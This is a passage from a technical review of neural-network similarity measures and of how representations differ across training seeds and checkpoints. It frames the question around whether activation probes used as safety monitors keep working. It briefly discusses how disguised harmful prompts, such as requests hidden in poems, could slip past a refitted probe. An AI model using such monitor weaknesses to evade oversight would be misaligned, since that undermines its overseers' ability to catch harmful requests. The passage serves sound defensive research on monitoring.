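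Linear CKA's advantage over CCA disappeared on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, comparing the 12 sublayers of their encoders on 75,804 tokens, and every measure did much better than guessing. For activations taken just after a sublayer adds its output back, the position closest to where most probes read, linear CKA found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time, PWCCA 87.0%, and the mean squared canonical correlation 95.2%. A nonlinear version of CKA did best, at 98.1%, but only with one setting of its kernel. So the evidence for preferring linear CKA to CCA comes mainly from image classifiers and is weak for the models that monitors read.

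The test also rewards only one ability. A measure can identify layers perfectly from their few largest components while being blind to everything else.

### Specificity and sensitivity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a measure should give small distances when only the seed differs (specificity) and large distances when a representation loses information that a probe could use (sensitivity). They tested measures for both properties on BERT base, which has 12 layers of width 768, and turned each similarity score into a distance by subtracting it from 1.

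The specificity test used five pairs of models with different pretraining seeds and compared every layer with every other. PWCCA failed the test because changing the seed affected it more than moving across the whole depth of the network. It placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other model than from any other layer of its own network, including the first and the last. CKA did much better, placing layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

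To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a single model's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured the representation's distance from the intact one and the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between representations from two seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
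|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The CKA distance did not exceed the difference between two seeds until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. As in the worked example, the components deleted from this real model's representation have little variance, so CKA gives them almost no weight, but the probe's performance depends on them.

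Ding and colleagues point out that these tests rest partly on intuition. Some seeds produce models that behave differently, and a good measure should reflect that. The researchers therefore also took the best-performing representation in a collection as a reference and used rank correlations to check whether representations further from it also differed more in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly.

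| What varies | Performance in question | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | unusual inference problems | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym problems | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
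| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical problems | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The main argument for Procrustes distance is that it is never far behind the best measure in the first three rows. The last two rows are more worrying because, when both seeds changed, none of the measures was much help in predicting which models would cope with unfamiliar problems. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models varied less in accuracy than in the third row, where accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

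Other comparisons are inconclusive. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that little work has examined how representational similarity relates to behaviour. In one experiment it describes, researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and both Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the change in behaviour better than CCA did.

### Scores that come from chance

A CKA of 0.9 sounds high, but unrelated representations can reach it if there are few inputs and many dimensions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out the numerator for two independent sets of random activations that vary equally in all directions. Its expected size isn't zero, and relative to the denominator it grows with the ratio of width to sample size. Working out the denominator as well gives, for two representations of width $p$,

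$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With a width of 4,096, the chance level is 0.90 on the 450 prompts of XSTest and 0.04 on 100,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still depends on the model, which makes raw scores hard to compare across model sizes. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased estimator that removes this effect and ranges from −1 to 1.

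Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each activation of the first model is paired with the wrong input in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times. Let $\tau$ be the value that marks off the top 5% of all these scores, including the real one. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

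$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This inflates the result further, because deeper models have more layer pairs and the maximum is taken over more scores. Correcting for this requires shuffling the inputs, searching all the layers again, and calibrating the reported score against the resulting maximum.

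The correction matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that more capable networks converge on a common representation, even across vision and language. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is only about 1% here and doesn't depend on width, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

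This conclusion may be premature. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that calibrating the maximum can remove a real trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective number of dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 models, this calibration turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. They regard global convergence as an open question. Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With more inputs and the same number of neighbours, the neighbours lie closer together, so the measure tests agreement at a finer scale. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of inputs and picked layers in the same way.

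### Scores that come from the inputs

Shuffling corrects for chance, but two networks can also get a high similarity score because some inputs resemble each other more than others. Two nearly identical images will have similar activations in almost any network, trained or not, at least in the early layers.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show this with image classifiers. They made two meaningless networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one, and found that the two had a first-layer CKA of 0.99. A trained network and its fine-tuned version, which should share low-level features, scored only 0.95.

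Their remedy, deconfounded CKA, compares the inputs as well. Let $K_0$ contain the dot products between the raw inputs, and let $K = XX^\top$. They fit $K$ as a multiple of $K_0$ by least squares and keep the residual,

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the products. They do the same for the second network, remove any negative eigenvalues so that the residuals are valid similarity matrices again, and compute CKA on the results. The noise networks then scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72, which is the right order. This demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample bias may have contributed to the original 0.99.

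In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often a pair of properly trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, plain CKA scored between 0% and 28% of the trained pairs significantly higher, depending on how the random networks were made, while deconfounded CKA did so for all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished many trained pairs from random ones. Applying deconfounded CKA to language models also requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two raw texts, a choice that images don't require.

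The choice of inputs affects the result even without this confound. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used CKA to identify which of several image architectures had produced a set of activations. The right architecture scored highest, but some wrong ones came close, and the margin depended on the type of images. The team would learn fairly little about a harmful-request monitor from a CKA computed on encyclopedia text.

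### Changing the score without changing the function

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) consider a copy of $X$ in which some of the activations are shifted together in one direction. They prove that, as the shift grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that is usually small. The shift soon dominates the copy's variance, so CKA mostly compares the original geometry with variation along a single direction.

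Such a shift can be harmless. Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's last hidden layer, fitted linear boundaries between the ten classes, and moved one class further away from the boundaries. CKA between the two versions fell towards 0, even though a single linear classifier still sorted both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one image out of 10,000 far enough had a similar effect. They report that earlier work had traced one striking pattern in the CKA scores of large networks to a few dominant inputs, so the concern isn't only theoretical.

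They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping their outputs. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. They could make all its layers score as similar with an accuracy of 85.5%, or all score as different with an accuracy of 85.4%. They also produced layer-by-layer score maps that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.3%. Nobody trains ordinary models this way, so these results give little evidence of how often CKA misleads in practice, but they do rule out any general inference from a CKA score to behaviour.

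Irrelevant noise is a more common cause of low scores. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to a small value that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The signal that a probe reads might still be present in directions that the noise barely affects.

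### What a similarity score means for a probe

There is an exact connection between these measures and linear probes, which also explains why a high score can't vouch for any particular one. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a target vector $z$ with one number per input, for instance 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. They fit the best linear readout $w$ of $z$ from $X$ and the best readout $v$ from $Y$, each with a penalty that keeps the readout small. The fitted predictions are $Xw = K_Xz$ and $Yv = K_Yz$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are similarity matrices whose form depends on the penalty. The agreement between the predictions is their dot product,

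$$Xw\cdot Yv = z^\top K_XK_Y\,z.$$

The average of this quantity over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1 is $\text{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^\top$, and dividing the average by the geometric mean of $\text{Tr}(K_X^2)$ and $\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)$ gives linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the predictions and both models have the same width, the same division gives the mean squared canonical correlation. So CKA and CCA both measure how well the two models' best readouts agree on average, and differ only in the penalty on the readouts.

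The average is over tasks whose labels are uncorrelated across inputs, so two paraphrases of the same request are as likely to get opposite labels as equal ones. Almost none of these tasks resemble a property that anyone would monitor.

CKA also gives tasks very unequal weight. When a readout's weights are penalised, its predictions are small along directions with little variance. In the worked example, predictions for a target along the first direction are 100 times larger than for one along the second, so the first target counts 10,000 times as much in the average of $X$ with itself. CKA is therefore 0.99995 even though the agreement on the second target is exactly 0. The harmful-request probe doesn't share this weighting, because it standardises every coordinate before fitting, which would make the small direction as easy to read as the large one.

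Harvey and colleagues also show that, among all targets of length 1, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. Whenever one model lacks a direction that the other has, the lowest agreement is at most 0. It is 0 in the example, and it can be negative. Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA in one respect, though it too describes only the average. If it is small (after matching normalisation), the average difference between the two models' predictions must also be small. The reverse doesn't hold when the representations differ a little along many directions.

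CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations by design. If someone rotates a model's residual stream, CKA between the old and new activations is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, but a frozen probe trained on the old activations may rank prompts no better than chance on the new ones. Even a perfect score is therefore evidence only about probes fitted separately on each model, unless the coordinates are known to have stayed in place.

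For a single monitor, it makes more sense to use the monitor's own labels as $z$, which Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons with a specific hypothesis. This requires labelled prompts, and with those one can also run the old probe on the new activations and fit a new probe to them.

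## What networks trained from different seeds share

Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds may give the same answers, arrange inputs in a similar geometry, let a newly trained linear probe recover the same properties, contain matching neurons, or use the same algorithm. Similarity in one of these respects doesn't guarantee similarity in the others. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because pretraining a large model many times is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter runs of Llama 2 with different seeds, but those checkpoints aren't public.

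### Outputs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five PolyPythia runs at each of the five sizes. They computed the KL divergence between two runs' predictions in the same context, then averaged over pairs of runs and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The average went through four phases:

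- Until about step 16 (of 143,000), every run's predictions are close to uniform, and the divergence hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the runs become much more alike. They all learn how common each token is, and mostly ignore context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs start using context and move sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. This happens faster in larger models, while the smallest ones finish about as far apart as they began.

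The loss falls throughout training, so for a while the runs get better at predicting text while becoming less like each other.

The average also hides large differences between tokens. Runs end up agreeing well on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and much less on rare tokens and content words. On rare tokens they disagree more at the end of training than before it started. (Untrained networks agree only because they all give nearly uniform predictions.)

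van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the seed-0 run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact of all runs starting with the same wrong answers.

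Across the 50 runs, accuracy varied little between models of the same size trained from different seeds, except for two 410-million-parameter models (seeds 3 and 4) that had sudden spikes in training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues assigned each checkpoint to one of five states using statistics of the weights, such as their norms. The two runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped. This can't yet be used as an early warning, because reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Two failures in ten runs at the largest size is a lot, but ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

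### Equal test scores, different generalisation

Similar accuracy on an ordinary test set is weak evidence that two runs have learned the same thing. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

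The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a test set designed to catch reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where chance is 50%. Presumably MNLI contains too few such examples to penalise the shortcut much, so training can produce models with or without it.

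In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use "underspecification" to mean that the training recipe and ordinary test data don't determine which of many equally accurate models training produces. They also found that checkpoints of one architecture differed substantially on several stress tests.

These are old results on small models, but later work found the same pattern when the pretraining seed also varied. *The MultiBERTs* fine-tuned each of its 25 pretrained models five times and measured how often pairs of fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

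| Test examples | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS examples where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on those HANS examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that the pretraining seed accounted for most of the variation in generalisation. But fine-tuning alone can also produce large differences, as it did among McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, which all shared one pretraining seed.

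The differences can also show up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that grouped the same 100 models by whether low-loss paths connected their weights. The two resulting groups were essentially the same as those formed by whether the models used the word-overlap shortcut. So models that start from the same pretrained weights can still end up in separate low-loss regions.

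Some differences in test scores between seeds, however, arise only because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points for an unlimited test set, so most of the spread came from the particular test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the spread would remain with an unlimited test set. The range from 0% to 66.2% on HANS is far too wide to be an effect of test-set size.

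### Geometry and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds have fairly similar overall geometry. In the tests on image classifiers, translation models and BERT, a good similarity measure could usually match a layer to the corresponding layer of another run. More recent papers give less direct evidence of the same similarity. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a language model from three seeds, measured CKA between the layers within each run, and found very similar patterns across the runs. All three runs reused transformer blocks that had already been trained on formal derivations, so they had more in common than runs from scratch. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) drew two-dimensional maps of tokens for four seeds. The large-scale layout was the same in all four, but one feature, a "fin" associated with spacing, developed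 differently in two of them.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose something much stronger, that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models differ in architecture, training data and type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the reasoning. Images and text are both projections of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should end up representing the same structure. The main empirical evidence is that more capable models have more similar representations.

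Researchers disagree about how much this trend establishes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. But when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity, the trend in CKA weakened. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction also largely removed the trends in SVCCA and Procrustes distance, while the trends in three measures based on nearest neighbours remained. Even where models agree on which inputs are neighbours, they don't agree on how far apart those inputs are.

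Shi and colleagues dispute how that correction was applied, and they also think the original evidence supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. They rank criteria for alignment from weak to strong, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim at the top.

Researchers disagree partly about what would count as convergence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first saying which changes of coordinates to ignore. If any linear map is allowed, convergence on a finite sample can become almost trivial, as when a model has more dimensions than there are test prompts. If distances have to match exactly, models with different widths and training objectives generally can't do this. Whether two models converge also depends on the inputs, since they can arrange one set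 of texts identically and another differently.

Other objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but argues that this wouldn't justify inferring a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the proposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events, not a representation, so it's unclear how representations could converge to it.

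This dispute matters less for monitors than it might seem. The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that models agree on which inputs are neighbours. Like CKA, neighbour overlap ignores rotations, so even a perfect score wouldn't justify applying a frozen probe to another seed. It also wouldn't guarantee that a linear probe could read the same property in both models, because the same neighbourhoods can lie along a straight line in one model and a tangled curve in the other.

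### What a linear probe can read

The most direct test is to fit a new probe on each run, which van der Wal and colleagues did for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. Probe scores followed similar curves in all the runs, improving between about step 1,000 and step 10,000 and then mostly staying level. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99, which is some reason to expect the same of larger models.

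These results are encouraging for refitting probes, but they don't show whether the directions match between runs, because each probe learned its own. Each probe also learned its own weighted sum over all layers, so the scores might barely change if a property moved from layer 10 to layer 14 in another run. That move could still make a monitor that always reads layer 10 less accurate.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. *The MultiBERTs* trained two-layer classifiers on top of frozen encoders to decide which person a pronoun refers to. On Winogender, a test with sentences about 60 occupations, accuracy was $62.6 \pm 1.2\%$ across pretraining seeds. But the correlation between a classifier's gender bias for an occupation and the actual share of men and women in it varied from classifier to classifier, from about 0.1 to 0.7.

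The researchers trained five classifiers on each encoder, so some of that range came from the classifiers' own seeds. To separate this from the effect of the pretraining seed, they averaged the five scores for each encoder. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11; it would have been 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. They also trained 25 more classifiers on each of several encoders. The mean correlation was 0.368 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a difference that is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.009$). Classifiers can therefore rely on stereotypes to quite different degrees even when their encoders have equally useful representations.

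A harmful-request probe could have the same problem on rare inputs. Suppose a team validates its probe on 1,000 harmful prompts, ten of which use an unusual disguise, such as hiding the request in a poem. On network A, the probe catches 80% of the prompts, including all ten disguised ones. On network B, a refitted probe misses those ten but catches just as many of the others, so its detection rate is 79%. The standard error of each rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so the team would have no reason to suspect a difference.

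These experiments tested answers and pronoun classifiers, not harmfulness probes, so the risk to monitors is an inference. But networks trained from different seeds differed most on rare tokens and unusual sentences, and people trying to evade a monitor will look for unusual inputs. It therefore seems sensible to collect a separate, larger set of labelled examples for each rare kind of input that matters, and to test the refitted probe on each set.

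### Individual neurons

Early work compared networks neuron by neuron. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds, all with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

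They also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that networks often share small subspaces but divide them between units differently. One network might use six units for human faces and another five. The evidence covers only the first two layers, since predictions in the later ones were poor even without the penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders, whose individual latents vary with the seed used to train the autoencoder while the subspaces they span recur.

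Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, extended neuron matching to language models. They recorded the feed-forward neurons of five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens, and scored each neuron $i$ of model $a$ by its excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\right).$$

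Here $\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The baseline $\bar\rho$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of model $m$. Subtracting the baseline removes similarity that doesn't depend on individual neurons.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for calling a neuron universal. The figure was 4.16% for the small GPT-2 and 1.26% for Pythia-160M. The score is an average over four models, so a neuron can pass the threshold without having a match in every one. However, the universal neurons' best matches were about equally strong in all four, with the highest and lowest correlations differing by 0.105 on average.

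Many universal neurons have simple interpretations. Some fire on a single word or letter, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to medical text or place names in one region. Gurnee and colleagues also found patterns that can be seen without matching individual neurons between models. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of related tokens become common after the middle layers, but neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them near the end.

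A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracked universal neurons through the training of five small GPT-2 models. Their share rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. The final share would be 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6. Setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer, whereas removing all the others changed them very little. The last result needs replication, because it would be surprising if a model could lose about 94% of its feed-forward neurons at once with so little effect.

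For now, if a monitor reads one particular neuron, that neuron is unlikely to have a counterpart in another training run unless it detects something very simple.

### The same kind of algorithm with different parts

It's hard to tell whether two language models trained from different seeds use the same algorithm, because nobody knows the full algorithm of either. So Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on a task where they could work out the algorithm. The network receives two elements of a finite group and has to output their combination. A finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with 113 sides. For these rotations, the task is addition modulo 113, because rotating by $a$ steps and then by $b$ steps is the same as rotating by $a+b$ steps, minus 113 if the sum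 is 113 or more.

Earlier work had found how networks solve this case. For some whole number $k$, let $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then does the following:

1. It turns the two inputs into the angles $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Its hidden layer combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, for instance $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$.
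3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $2\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

Any $k$ from 1 to 56 works. With $k=1$ alone, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next number (2 against 1.997). Networks add up the scores for several values of $k$, which all peak at the right answer but give their next-highest scores to different wrong answers.

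Chughtai and colleagues generalised this algorithm to any finite group by replacing the angles with small matrices whose products follow the group's rules. Each group has a fixed list of basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations, which take the place of $k$. The network they studied most closely combined reorderings of five objects. Two of the six non-trivial sets explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores, and keeping only the part of the scores explained by those two sets reduced the test loss by 70%.

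Networks trained from different seeds consistently used this kind of algorithm, but they differed in which irreducible representations they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but not particular features. Strong universality would require every network to learn the same features.

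Because of this difference, a linear probe can work on one network and fail on another, even after refitting. In an idealised example, network A uses only $k=1$, network B uses only $k=20$, and a probe on the hidden layer predicts whether the sum (modulo 113) is at most 56. In A, the sums 0 to 112 lie in order around a circle, so a straight line separates the lower half from the upper half. In B, consecutive sums are 20 places apart on the circle, so the two halves are interleaved, and the best line classifies only 61 of the 113 sums correctly (54%). CKA between the two hidden layers is exactly 0 over all inputs, although both networks always rank the right answer first.

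This doesn't contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, because the two networks give different probabilities to the wrong answers. A nonlinear probe could still recover the property from B, since each sum has its own point on the circle. Real networks use several values of $k$, which makes such a complete failure less likely. Language models also learn from far more varied data, and the seven properties in the PolyPythia experiment were about equally readable in every run. The example shows that a linear probe's success on one seed can depend on an arbitrary choice made during training, so it's worth refitting the probe on more than one seed before concluding that the training recipe reliably makes the property readable.

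## How representations change during pretraining

Checkpoints of one pretraining run all come from the same initial weights, so they can share coordinates in a way that networks trained from different seeds can't. In the open models that researchers have tracked, they do so only after roughly the first 1% of training, during which most middle-layer features begin to form and their directions change almost completely. The directions keep changing after that, but slowly enough that a probe fitted fairly early can still work at the end.

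### Similarity between checkpoints

The simplest check is to run the same texts through two checkpoints and compare the activations. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) for the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each. They measured the cosine similarity between raw activations. Unlike CKA, this changes when the coordinates rotate, so it is more relevant to whether a frozen probe still works. They also tracked how often each model preferred the correct verb form for a given subject.

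Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000 of 143,000), Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%, and its activations changed sharply. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, about 1% of the way through training, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens. Flat accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the activations have stopped changing.

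It's less clear which layers settle first. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different epochs. The layers changed at about the same times in a vision transformer, but not in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. When ResNet-18 was trained with the Adam optimiser, its first layer ended up more similar to its random initial state than to its state at the best early-stopping point. This is weak evidence about language models, which rarely see the same text thousands of times. Because CKA ignores rotations, it is also no evidence about whether their coordinates are stable.

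*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, most features in the first two layers already exist at initialisation. This is probably because those layers mainly respond to single tokens. Most of the middle layers develop on a common schedule. A feature that exists from the start can still change direction later, so a frozen probe is not necessarily most reliable in the first two layers.

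### Following features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that encodes several checkpoints' activations for the same token as one list of latent strengths. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from that list using a separate dictionary. Each latent therefore has one strength per token, shared across checkpoints, but its own direction at each checkpoint. A sparsity penalty shrinks the length of that direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent.

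If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

Column $i$ of $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$ gives the direction of latent $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation of length by fitting linear probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a latent fires. The probes' error fell as the column got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

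In crosscoders fitted to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model, most latents follow one of two patterns. Some exist in the untrained network, weaken and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others start forming around step 1,000. Before that step, the models mostly learn how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another.

Simpler features tend to appear earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while latents that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The pattern is loose, though: when a language model rated the complexity of 100 latents, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time at which the latents peaked.

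Once formed, most features last for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Of these checkpoints, 20 come before step 10,000, including 11 before step 1,000, so a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present in only 21, or 66%. This means that most features that form around step 1,000 last for nearly all the rest of training.

Feature directions are less stable. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal. After that they rotate gradually, and the final directions are still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. A probe fitted at step 500 would therefore probably be useless by step 2,000, while one fitted at step 5,000 would have a reasonable chance of still working at later checkpoints.

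The schedule doesn't seem to depend on the seed. Ge and colleagues found the same transition around step 1,000 in two more seeds of Pythia-160M, and a similar one in a GPT-2 model. The Pythia transition falls between steps 256 and 2,000, the period in which Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of different Pythia seeds move apart. Separate runs thus seem to form their features at the same time, though not necessarily in the same directions.

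Features can also change in importance while accuracy stays level. Bayazit and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would hurt the model's choice of verb form at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the sum of the three. A latent for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy was about the same at 4 and 286 billion tokens. Most of the important latents mattered at both of these checkpoints, but many mattered almost exclusively at one.

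Some of this turnover may be an artifact of the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues describe a feature for long repeated passages. Their crosscoder split it into several latents, each active during a different part of training, and larger dictionaries split it into more. So when a latent appears to die, the feature's firing pattern may only have changed enough for another latent to represent it.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

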